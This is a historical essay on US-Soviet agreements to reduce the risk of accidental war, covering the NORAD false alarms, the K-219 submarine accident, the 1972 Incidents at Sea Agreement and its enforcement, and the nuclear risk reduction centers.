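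Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to Carter in a report that Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that officers had noticed within a minute that satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. Participants in a conference call judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Brown found this reassuring overall. He wrote that Congress, the media and allies might need answers, but did not list Moscow.

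The declassified papers contain no sign that Washington notified Moscow under the 1971 agreement. The best evidence that it did not is that Brezhnev's message to Carter began, "Reports have been received". The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered the message to the State Department by hand. The secretary of state's evening report to the president (Vance, 1979) dates the delivery to November 13, two days after American newspapers ran the story. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had already noticed the alert.

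Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow such a thing. He was even more alarmed that, according to the reports, neither Carter nor his defence secretary had known about it at the time. He wrote that the world could find itself on the brink without the president's knowledge, and he wanted errors excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He did not mention the 1971 agreement.

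He may have seen no breach of the agreement. Article 3 covers the detection of unidentified objects, and on November 9 the sensors had detected nothing, because the objects on the screens came from a computer. On that reading, American officials would have had to notify Moscow in 1960, had the agreement existed, when echoes from the moon registered as a missile attack on a radar in Greenland, but not in 1979, when the screens showed something far more frightening. American officials could also have argued that an error caught in six minutes never created a risk of war. Article 5 and its 666 message fit the case better, since fighters and a command aircraft had taken off and a Soviet observer might have wondered why. But Article 5 only permits a government to explain its actions and does not require it to.

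Officials arguing over how to answer Brezhnev worried that his letter would hurt support for new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, which NATO governments were due to vote on in December. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that the letter was the start of a propaganda campaign that might turn Europeans against the missiles, and urged a sharp reply. The U.S. Department of State raised the same fear in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), sent to NATO on November 28, before Washington had answered Moscow. The telegram also gave diplomats a detailed account of the false alarm to share with allied governments.

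Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. In a memo (U.S. Department of State, 1979), he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him. He asked whether Americans would not worry if they learned that a similar error had sent a dozen Soviet planes into the air. He drafted a short reply that called Brezhnev's concern understandable, said the press accounts were incomplete and agreed that there should be no errors in such matters.

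The United States replied on December 4 that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. A mid-level official handed the reply to a Soviet diplomat, though Brezhnev had written to the president personally. Two weeks later the Soviet embassy answered that Moscow had not meant to start a polemic. Brezhnev had relied on newspaper stories because he had no other information. The stories did not mention the call to Brzezinski, but Brezhnev was right that nobody had told Carter or Brown during the alarm.

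Seven months later, on June 3 and June 6, 1980, there were two more false alarms. A NORAD computer sent out messages in which some of the zeros in the count of incoming missiles had turned into twos. Each alarm lasted about three minutes, according to the State Department memo *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980). Bomber crews started their engines both times. Engineers blamed a 46-cent computer chip, but Brown had to tell a surprised Carter that they could not make it fail again in tests.

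The released papers again contain no notice to Moscow. As Bartholomew had expected, the Soviets complained. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised the alerts with the American ambassador, and on June 16 Dobrynin asked the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, about them. Muskie replied that human judgment would keep a false signal from causing a war. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked a Pentagon official whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and respond with one of theirs. He said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. A prompt message could interrupt this kind of chain reaction, but the official's answer suggests that nobody had planned to send one.

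Censors cut much of Brown's reporting on the 1980 alarms before its release, and no full log of hotline traffic is public, so a brief coded message could have gone unnoticed. This is unlikely, because Soviet officials asked Washington in both years what had happened, and no American reply on record mentions an earlier notice, which would have been the obvious answer.

The Soviet Union had false alarms too. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes one from January 1978, when a commander showing a radar station to a senior party official switched its computer to training mode without telling anyone. The system reported a missile attack from China, and officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 another station treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Podvig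 mentions no message to Washington about either incident. He warns that Soviet documents on accidents are almost nonexistent and that most of what we know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. We cannot say whether the Soviet government was more or less open than the American one, but neither seems to have volunteered anything about its warning system.

### The loss of K-219

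On October 3, 1986, leaking fuel caused an explosion in a missile tube aboard K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying 16 ballistic missiles on patrol north of Bermuda. The blast and fire killed three men, and a fourth, Sergei Preminin, died after shutting down a reactor by hand. The crew fought for three days to save the submarine, but a tow line broke and the submarine sank.

This time the Soviet government gave notice quickly. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, sent President Ronald Reagan a message two hours before the official news agency, Tass, reported the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. He assured Reagan there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, accidental launch or radioactive contamination. The White House praised the speed of the notice and offered help. The National Security Archive (2016), which published the record of a Politburo meeting held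 after the sinking, dates the notice to October 3, while Reagan (1986), in *Diary Entry*, noted the call on October 4.

Neither the Archive's summary of the Politburo record nor the American accounts mention the 1971 agreement, and by Moscow's description of the accident, Article 2 did not apply because there was no possible detonation to report. Gorbachev seems to have acted for other reasons. In April his government had at first hidden the Chernobyl reactor disaster, and had lost credibility as a result. "Seems Chernobyl had an effect," Reagan wrote. The two men were also due to meet in Iceland a week later, and both wanted the summit to go well. At the Politburo meeting, Gorbachev mentioned that Reagan had thanked him and proposed informing the Americans, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Tass, as they had done the last time.

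The accident was also difficult to hide, because the crippled submarine and Soviet rescue ships were a few hundred miles from Bermuda. A similar accident happened nine years earlier, in September 1977, when a crew in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast, damaged a nuclear-armed missile while loading it onto a submarine. The missile caught fire and exploded, throwing its warhead into the water, and a team later recovered the warhead intact. Podvig, whose source is a Russian article published in 2008, doesn't mention any notice to a foreign government. The 1977 accident fits Article 2 better than K-219 does, because an explosion threw a warhead loose, but it happened in a closed Soviet port under a more secretive leadership.

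Even basic facts about such accidents remain uncertain. The Archive says K-219 had about 30 warheads, but Podvig counts only 25 nuclear weapons in total that sank with three Soviet submarines, presumably including K-219.

### Why a government keeps quiet

Odom and the State Department feared that the Soviet Union would use the false alarm as propaganda and frighten allies at a bad moment. A report can also reveal a warning system's weaknesses to an enemy, or raise doubts about whether it works at all. The officers who know most about a failure are often the ones it embarrasses. Before November 1979, NORAD staff had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose research the National Security Archive summarizes, found that defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the system's design.

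A false alarm is especially awkward to report, both while it lasts and afterward. During the alarm, nobody knows that it is false. By sending the 222 message, Washington would have told Moscow that it thought it might be under attack, which a nervous Soviet commander could read as a sign that the United States was about to launch its missiles. Once the alarm is over, a message can do little to reduce the danger and may cause a lot of embarrassment.

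Suppose, using invented numbers, that admitting a failure does a government 10 units of harm, and that hiding it does none if the secret holds but 25 if the story gets out. If *q* is the chance of a leak, hiding the failure does 25 × *q* units of harm on average, so reporting is better for the government only when *q* is above 40 percent. The chance of a leak was close to 100 percent for K-219 and probably close to zero for the missile in Kamchatka.

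The American false alarm of 1979 leaked in two days, so *q* should have been high. But the leak had little consequence for Washington beyond a letter that it brushed aside. If getting caught is no worse than owning up, silence is the better choice at any value of *q*. Nothing in the 1971 agreement made getting caught worse, and Brezhnev did not use the agreement to make it worse. This may be because the Soviet Union had false alarms of its own to keep quiet about, although the record contains no direct evidence of his reasons.

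A duty to report one's own failures therefore works best for failures that a rival is likely to discover anyway. That is less than the drafters of Articles 2 and 3 presumably hoped for, but it is still useful. American aircrews could see that K-219 was burning but not whether its missiles might launch, and Gorbachev's message addressed that question.

A stricter text might have achieved more. The 1971 wording let each government decide whether an event "could create a risk" of war. The negotiators could instead have required notification after events the other side could see, such as the emergency takeoff of a command aircraft, with an explanation due within a day. Confidentiality would also have helped, since Odom's main objection was to how Moscow would use the story, but it would have been hard to guarantee. By November 15, 1979, two days after Dobrynin delivered Brezhnev's private message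 of complaint, Tass was making the same complaint in public.

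## The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in Moscow on May 25, 1972. American officials could keep quiet about a false alarm on their own screens, but both crews see a collision at sea, and either can photograph it and complain. The agreement gave the two navies a set of rules for such encounters and regular meetings to argue about the rules.

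### Collisions and close passes

Until about 1960, most dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened in the air. American planes flew along the Soviet border, and for some years across it, to take photographs and record electronic signals. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites an estimate that the United States lost more than 200 airmen in these clashes. There was less trouble at sea because the Soviet navy seldom went far from home.

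In the mid-1960s Soviet warships began to challenge American ones on every ocean. The naval historian David Winkler described their methods in a paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, dazzled them with searchlights, fired flares and steered dangerously close while carriers were launching planes or taking on supplies. A carrier has to hold a steady course to do either, so even a small ship can disrupt the work by getting in front of it.

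American officers did the same. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who became head of the US Navy in 1970, had confronted a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962. He called such encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken" and acknowledged that both sides took part, although official statements always blamed the Russians. His Soviet counterpart, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, complained that American warplanes shadowed Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them.

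The American public learned of the problem in May 1967, when the destroyer USS *Walker* was hunting submarines in the Sea of Japan. The *Walker* was manoeuvring to stop Soviet ships from disrupting flights off the carrier USS *Hornet*, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). On May 10 the *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer, and the United States immediately protested to the Soviet embassy in Washington. The next day another Soviet destroyer crashed into the *Walker*, and the United States protested again.

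Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, proposed that the government consider letting the Navy open fire when Soviet ships behaved this way. That would have made it much easier for a nervous captain to start a war. President Johnson regretted the collisions but chose a different approach.

### Two and a half years without an answer

The United States proposed talks on safety at sea in the spring of 1968. The Federation of American Scientists dates the offer to March, while Winkler gives April 16. Moscow did not respond, even after May 25, when a Soviet bomber making close passes by the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea and its whole crew died.

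Incidents became less common in late 1968 and throughout 1969. Redden and Saunders think American statements of concern were one of several reasons. Incidents increased again in 1970, starting with Okean, a Soviet exercise involving more than 200 ships.

On November 10, 1970, Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet Foreign Ministry told Boris Klosson, the acting head of the American embassy, that "competent organs" in Moscow were ready to talk. American officials had not expected this, and Klosson could only guess at the reason. One possible reason was that a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* the night before, and Soviet sailors had died. Winkler rejects this explanation, arguing that no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly. Moscow was also about to release an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia in a storm, and it may have wanted to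 repair some of the damage from the quarrel over him.

A more durable Soviet motive may have been to restrain the navy's own inexperienced captains. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, Captain Robert Congdon, a member of the American delegation, tried to talk to a young Soviet commander and noticed that the man's hands were shaking. A senior Soviet captain who was interpreting took Congdon aside and explained that the navy had grown very fast and had given its new missile ships to officers in their early thirties because they knew the weapons. He said that some of them lacked maturity or skill in handling ships, and that the navy wanted "some controls". Congdon was paraphrasing from memory two decades later, but his story fits the Soviet position in the talks. The Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to set exact minimum distances for ships and aircraft, which an inexperienced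 captain can follow more easily than an instruction to be careful.

Winkler considers other motives. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown to more than thirteen million tons of cargo capacity, and Western navies could easily have harassed it. The Soviet navy also ranked low among the country's armed services, and an agreement would make it the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. Redden and Saunders suspect that fear of escalation mattered most to both governments, though they concede there is too little evidence to weigh the motives precisely.

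### Bargaining over distance

The first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971. John Warner, the under secretary of the Navy, led the American side. The two delegations reached a provisional understanding that met all the major American objectives, but the Soviets had agreed to postpone some issues that Warner had no authority to discuss, mainly encounters between aircraft. In *NSSM ON US-SOVIET INCIDENTS AT SEA TALKS* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971), a White House aide passed on Warner's warning that Moscow would expect concessions on aircraft before giving final approval. The aide recommended a study to ensure that any second round would protect American operations and intelligence gathering.

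Intelligence was also the main reason the Americans refused fixed distances. A minimum distance would have kept their ships and planes further from the Soviet equipment they wanted to observe. In principle it would have restricted Soviet observers equally, but American naval intelligence argued that the Soviets had less to lose. American ships opened to visitors on hundreds of foreign port calls, while Soviet ships were much harder to board. The Americans also worried about setting a precedent for separate negotiations on the law of the sea.

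The government that had asked for the talks rejected a safety rule partly out of concern for relative gains, because the rule would have burdened its rival less. The hotline agreement had even terms, so neither government had to choose between safety and its relative position.

The delegations met again in Washington on May 17, 1972, days before President Nixon left for a summit in Moscow. The Soviets accepted general rules of conduct on the understanding that they could bring up fixed distances again later. Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement at the summit, where it received little attention compared with the new limits on nuclear weapons.

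### Rules for captains and pilots

INCSEA requires ships to follow the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions. It then adds duties for the situations that had caused the most trouble:

- **Formations:** Ships must not hinder the manoeuvres of the other navy's formations. They must keep well clear of ships that are launching or landing aircraft or resupplying at sea. Formations, in turn, must not manoeuvre in internationally recognized traffic lanes.
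- **Surveillance:** A ship that is watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching.
- **Mock attacks:** Ships may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges.
- **Signals:** Ships within sight of each other must use agreed international signals. During exercises with submerged submarines, they must display the signal that warns other ships.
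- **Aircraft:** Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution. They may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- **Warnings:** Each side must normally give three to five days' notice of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The surveillance rule allows spying to continue. Both navies wanted to keep watching each other, and the rule only restrained how they did it.

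The agreement leaves each captain to judge what "caution" and "well clear" mean. A fixed distance would have been easier to enforce, but even with a limit of 1,000 yards, a ship's crew would have had little time to decide whether a plane at that limit was attacking, because a jet flying at 500 knots covers that distance in less than four seconds. Soviet delegates proposed fixed distances again at later meetings, and the Americans always refused. Some of those Americans later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal had probably been a sincere attempt to address a real problem.

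The United States also insisted on leaving out rules for submarines operating against other submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry. A submarine depends on staying hidden, so the American navy presumably did not want rules that might require its captains to reveal themselves. As a result, the agreement offered little protection against an underwater collision between two vessels that might both carry nuclear weapons.

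The agreement had a smaller gap in its coverage of nonmilitary ships, which the two governments partly closed within a year. In a protocol signed in Washington on May 22, 1973, each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. This addressed part of Gorshkov's complaint about American planes and Soviet cargo vessels.

### A complaint from the Barents Sea

Under INCSEA, the two navies exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies in Washington and Moscow. They also meet once a year to review how the agreement is working, taking turns as host.

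The first review of the agreement opened in Washington on May 14, 1973. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* recounts that Vice Admiral John Weinel told his American delegation not to boast, not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. An airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was.

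The reviews were less friendly by 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That spring the US Navy sent a landing ship, the USS *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet antisubmarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* describes the resulting complaint. The United States counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between April 11 and 18, and Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents occurred on April 20 and 26.

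The next review was due to open in Moscow on May 12, and the head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing it. On April 29 Vice Admiral S. R. Foley asked the Pentagon's civilian leadership to approve a delay of 90 days if Hayward wanted one. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might claim that the Americans had broken the agreement and would have to renegotiate it, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Pentagon did not approve the delay, and the American delegation went to Moscow and raised the *Harlan County* incidents.

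The Americans showed their displeasure at the invasion of Afghanistan by turning down lavish entertainment outside Moscow. This annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded the country.

Winkler does not report whether the Soviets admitted fault over the *Harlan County*. A 1983 statement by Navy Secretary John Lehman is better evidence that the reviews changed behaviour. He said that when the Americans raised a recurring form of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters approached their bombers during exercises, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

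### How far incidents fell

Accounts of INCSEA often cite a fall from about 100 incidents a year to about 40 within two years. Pedrozo gives these figures in an article that argues against a similar agreement between the United States and China. His only source for them is a 2009 article in the journal *China Security* by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. Pedrozo does not say who counted the incidents, which year had 100, or what qualified as an incident. He cites the same article for the *Walker* collisions, which he dates to 1968 instead of 1967.

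The figures are also hard to reconcile with Winkler's own list. His 2017 book lists about 250 hostile encounters between American forces and the forces of the Soviet Union and its clients from 1945 to 1972, according to Bogart's (2018) review. That averages about nine a year. If the figure of 100 a year is correct, it must include many milder encounters that Winkler left out.

The number of incidents depends heavily on how they are defined. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, describe a naval incident as an event that endangers a ship or people, or would do so if nobody corrected it. They exclude deliberate attempts to cause harm, so some cases of intentional ramming might not count. The agreement could also have changed what captains reported. Captains who had once reported every close pass might have begun reporting only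 violations of the new rules, which would have lowered the count without any change in behaviour. But the complaint procedure also gave them a reason to report incidents that they would previously have left unreported.

Incidents fell in 1968 and 1969 without any agreement, then rose again. A fall over the two years after 1972 could therefore have been another temporary lull, or a result of the general improvement in relations, rather than an effect of the agreement.

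Other evidence makes a real and lasting decline in incidents likely. Pedrozo reports no serious incident between the American and Soviet navies during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when nearly 150 of their warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. In 1985, when relations had been poor for years, Lehman said that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". He was overseeing a large naval buildup against the Soviet Union, so he had little reason to flatter it, though he may have wanted to defend an arrangement that his own service ran. According to an Air University review, Winkler also found a steep decline in the number and severity of incidents.

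We can reasonably conclude that INCSEA reduced dangerous encounters, but not that it reduced them by 60 percent. A proper estimate would need a consistent definition of an incident and a record of how often the two navies met, since ships that rarely meet have few incidents regardless of the rules.

### Why the navies complied

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called INCSEA a "quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article in *International Security*. Privacy was probably one of its advantages. Before 1972, diplomats delivered protests while politicians argued in public, and each government had to defend its own captains. Under the agreement, an officer could take a complaint to an officer in the other navy, who could correct the behaviour without publicly admitting guilt.

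The navies also had professional reasons to cooperate. Officers on both sides knew how hard it was to handle a large ship at close quarters, and neither navy wanted to lose one in a reckless maneuver. The Soviet navy also wanted to protect its special relationship with the Americans. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the US delegation, thought the Americans regarded the agreement as technical, while the Soviets regarded it as something that set their navy apart from their other services. Winkler notes that the Soviets kept the same people on their delegations and were willing to admit violations.

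Both explanations depend largely on each navy having been vulnerable to the other. By the late 1960s, Soviet spy ships were operating off both American coasts and Soviet aircraft were following American fleets far from home. Redden and Saunders point out that these forces were as exposed to harassment as the American ones near the Soviet Union. A Soviet captain who endangered an American ship might therefore expect similar treatment for a Soviet ship. Crews could also see most violations for themselves, which made it easier to target retaliation and harder to maintain a false denial. The agreement on nuclear accidents lacked both this mutual exposure and violations that were easy to see.

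INCSEA was also narrow. Its rules did not require either navy to give up a ship, a weapon or an area of ocean, so officers could discuss a low pass or a blinding searchlight without first resolving their governments' dispute over Afghanistan. This helped the agreement survive bad relations, but it also meant the agreement could not resolve disputes over where ships were allowed to sail.

Improved relations in the early 1970s helped the two governments reach the agreement but cannot explain why it lasted. The annual reviews continued even though relations had collapsed by 1980.

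### The airliner search and the Black Sea

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet navy tried to interfere with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, a veteran of the annual reviews, called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement".

The United States protested through the INCSEA procedure. Foley, who had been willing to postpone the 1980 review, now commanded the Pacific Fleet. He summarized the American message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviets stopped. At the review in May 1984, Kurth found the Soviets unusually open about what their ships had done and eager to restore confidence.

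The story comes mainly from American officers, and the Soviets could have had other reasons for backing off. It is still strong evidence that the agreement worked, because the Soviet navy was privately trying to mend relations with the Americans while its government publicly defended the shootdown.

Soviet compliance was worse in the Black Sea. *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves 1993) describes more than 30 mock missile attacks by Soviet warplanes on two American destroyers in August 1979. In February 1984, Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of the destroyer USS *David R. Ray*, and a Soviet helicopter came within 30 feet of its deck. American officials considered this a breach of the spirit of the 1972 agreement.

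These encounters arose from a dispute over innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross a country's coastal waters peacefully on its way somewhere else. The United States held that warships had this right without asking permission. Soviet rules issued in 1983 allowed foreign warships to use only certain routes, none of them in the Black Sea. The American navy sent ships through the disputed waters because officials feared the United States could lose the right by never using it. Some Pentagon officials said the ships were also there to gather intelligence on Soviet defences.

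On February 12, 1988, the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* entered Soviet territorial waters near Sevastopol. A Soviet frigate warned the *Caron* by radio that it had orders to prevent the violation, up to the "extreme measure" of ramming the American ship. The *Caron* replied that it was engaged in innocent passage. At 10:02 a.m. a small Soviet frigate struck the *Caron* near the stern, scraping its paint. A minute later the larger frigate *Bezzavetnyi*, which had come within 50 feet of the *Yorktown*, turned into it. The collision tore off one of the *Bezzavetnyi*'s anchors and damaged two missile launch canisters on the *Yorktown*.

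The *Bezzavetnyi* threatened to strike again but stayed 300 yards away. Both American ships continued on their course and left Soviet waters before noon. Soviet officers later claimed no one had considered using weapons. They recalled that American sailors smiled, waved and took pictures, and that nobody in the *Bezzavetnyi*'s command centre put on a life jacket despite an order to do so.

The *Caron*'s crew reported the collision as an INCSEA violation, but the agreement applied to the high seas, and the ships were in waters that the United States accepted as Soviet territory. More importantly, the CIA concluded that Soviet political leaders had almost certainly approved the challenge and may have seen minor collisions as a "firm but measured response". INCSEA could help a navy restrain reckless captains, but it was much less useful when captains had been ordered to ram another ship.

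The two governments resolved the dispute through other talks. In June 1989 they signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which covered matters such as harmful lasers and interference with command networks but left open the question of innocent passage. In September they signed a joint interpretation of the law, under which warships could pass through territorial waters without notice or permission. Washington then told Moscow that it no longer had reason to test the point in Soviet waters, and Aceves found no further American incursions of this kind in the Black Sea.

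According to the State Department, the Soviets began negotiating seriously about innocent passage only after the 1988 confrontation. If so, the United States got the legal rule it wanted partly by taking a risk that accident-prevention agreements are supposed to reduce.

### Relations with Russia since 2014

Russia inherited the agreement, and by the 1990s it had similar ones with at least eleven other countries, including Britain, France and Japan. The annual reviews with the United States sometimes lapsed for several years, but the two navies continued to meet after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

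Dangerous flights also continued. In April 2016, Russian attack planes repeatedly buzzed the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and an American official estimated that one came within about 30 feet. Two months later the two navies met and reaffirmed INCSEA, as Stars and Stripes (2016) reported. The U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) records another review in July 2017, in Newport, Rhode Island. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. These passes may have been political signals, like the collisions of 1988. If so, better rules of airmanship would not have been enough to stop them.

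Russian officials were meanwhile hinting that they wanted to revise the agreement. In 2016, the chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee complained that it still set no distances. The historian Richard Moss suggested in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that Washington should consider the idea. He noted that modern sensors let ships and planes watch each other from further away, and that radar and cameras make distances easier to prove. American commanders also have a duty to defend their ships against hostile intent, which is hard to judge when a jet is flying over the deck at high speed. The old American argument about intelligence is therefore probably weaker than in 1972, and the argument for a clear limit is at least as strong.

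The latest publicly recorded review appears to have taken place in Moscow on May 25, 2021. The pandemic had prevented a meeting in 2020, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The United States halted military-to-military communication with Russia shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Winkler noted that the invasion could have justified withdrawing from agreements like INCSEA, but argued that INCSEA's negotiators had written it for such a period of tension.

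On February 5, 2026, the two countries agreed to resume high-level military dialogue (Reuters, *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks*, 2026). CBS News noted that this coincided with the expiry of the last treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the naval reviews have resumed. If they have not, the 1972 rules still apply, but the two navies no longer meet regularly to settle what those rules mean in practice.

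Russia still promotes agreements of this type. In October 2026 its embassy in Copenhagen announced that Denmark had refused to discuss one, according to *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* (Карташов, 2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. The embassy complained of three dangerous Danish approaches to Russian warships since August 2025. In one, it claimed, a helicopter came within 10 metres of a ship. During another, in September 2026, a Russian corvette fired two red signal flares towards a Danish helicopter. This is only Russia's account. An INCSEA-style agreement would have let Danish and Russian officers compare accounts in private.

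## The nuclear risk reduction centers from 1987 to today

The last of the four agreements created nuclear risk reduction centers (NRRCs) in Washington and Moscow. Officers staff both centers around the clock, and most of their messages have been routine notices of missile tests, bomber movements and inspections. The two American senators who proposed the centers had also wanted them to help manage crises.

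### The fears of 1983

Sam Nunn and John Warner first proposed "crisis control centers" for the two capitals in 1982. Warner had led the American side in the talks on incidents at sea ten years earlier. According to the State Department's short history, *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), the centers were to exchange information about missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, in quiet times as well as in crises.

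In 1983 a working group organized by the senators went further. Its plan, described in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), called for a 24-hour watch on any event that might lead to a nuclear incident. The two staffs would explain actions that the other side could misread, and stay in close contact during any incident of nuclear terrorism. They would also discuss nuclear doctrine, meaning each country's ideas about when and how it would use nuclear weapons. All these exchanges would be voluntary.

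Two serious scares followed within months. President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop missile defences, early that year. Soviet leaders worried that their forces could become vulnerable to an American first strike.

On September 26 the Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not escalate the alert. He later explained that nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

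In November 1983, NATO practised nuclear release procedures in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet officers misread some of NATO's communications as preparation for a real strike, and Soviet forces raised their readiness. Historians still disagree about how frightened the leaders in Moscow were. American intelligence agencies did not thoroughly investigate the Soviet reaction until 1990.

A center could have done little to help Petrov. The United States had no launch to announce, and if Soviet officers had asked, they would have heard the same denial that an attacker would give. Able Archer better supports the senators' plan, because NATO could have told Moscow beforehand that it was only an exercise.

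In 1984 Nunn and Warner sponsored a Senate resolution urging Reagan to negotiate with the Soviet Union on the centers. The resolution mentioned misjudgment and miscalculation, as well as terrorists with a nuclear weapon. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that many Americans feared a misreading or a third party would drag the superpowers into a war, while Soviet leaders worried mainly about the United States.

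### How the plan shrank

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to have experts study the idea of nuclear risk reduction centers. The experts met for three days in 1986 and the formal negotiators for three days in 1987, according to the dates in FAS's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, which reprints the text with an official narrative. Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement at the White House on September 15, 1987.

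The 1987 agreement has seven short articles. Each government must run a center in its capital, maintain a special facsimile link to the other center, and send representatives to a joint meeting at least once a year. Either government can withdraw on 12 months' notice. A protocol lists the notifications that the centers must carry. At first it listed only two kinds, the missile launch notices that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already required, so the centers opened without either government having promised to tell the other anything new.

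According to the official narrative, the centers do not replace the hotline and have no role in managing crises, though either side may send extra messages as a show of "good-will". At the signing, Reagan called the link the first new direct channel between the capitals since 1963 (American Presidency Project, 1987). He thanked Nunn and Warner for their counsel, although the agreement kept little of their plan for crisis management.

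Several American commentators blamed Reagan's own administration for this, suspecting that it had cut back the plan so that Congress would have less influence over the negotiations. Barry Blechman, a former member of the senators' working group, called his 1988 article on the agreement *A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk*. The choice of negotiators fits this suspicion, because Richard Perle, one of the two American cochairmen, was among Washington's best-known sceptics of arms control.

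CIA reports from the time, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, point to Moscow instead. At the exploratory meetings, the American delegation proposed various roles for the centers, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting the centers to nuclear matters.

The CIA reports are better evidence than the commentators' suspicions, since officials wrote them during the talks for readers inside the government. But they explain only the missing exercise notices, which would have been the most useful part of the plan in a case like Able Archer. The passages Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote don't show that American negotiators asked for crisis management or talks on doctrine, or that Soviet negotiators refused. The administration may have dropped those ideas before the talks began, in which case both accounts would be right about different parts of the plan.

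The loss may also have been smaller than the critics thought. In 1986 Blechman himself and Michael Krepon had expected most of the centers' work to be technical and to take place before a crisis. According to a 1987 National Academies of Sciences report, such centers might be better at avoiding crises than at managing them.

### How a notification travels

The American center began work on April 1, 1988, and sent its first treaty notification five days later. The first Soviet notification arrived on June 2. By then the centers had much more to do, because the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed a whole class of missiles, had just entered into force and required constant notices about inspections.

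The two governments had also concluded a new launch notification agreement at the Moscow summit that spring, as Fitzwater (1988) noted in *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater*. It closed the gaps in the 1971 duty by requiring at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch from land or submarine, wherever the missile comes down. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area.

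Suppose that the Russian navy plans such a test. Officers at the Russian center, in the Ministry of Defence, enter the date and the two areas in a format that both governments agreed on years ago. They send the message over a dedicated link to the American center, in the State Department. A watch officer there immediately translates it into English and passes it to the agencies that need it. If all goes well, American warning crews know about the missile before it leaves the water. Notice of an American test travels the other way. Between messages, the two staffs test the line every two hours, with a person at each end.

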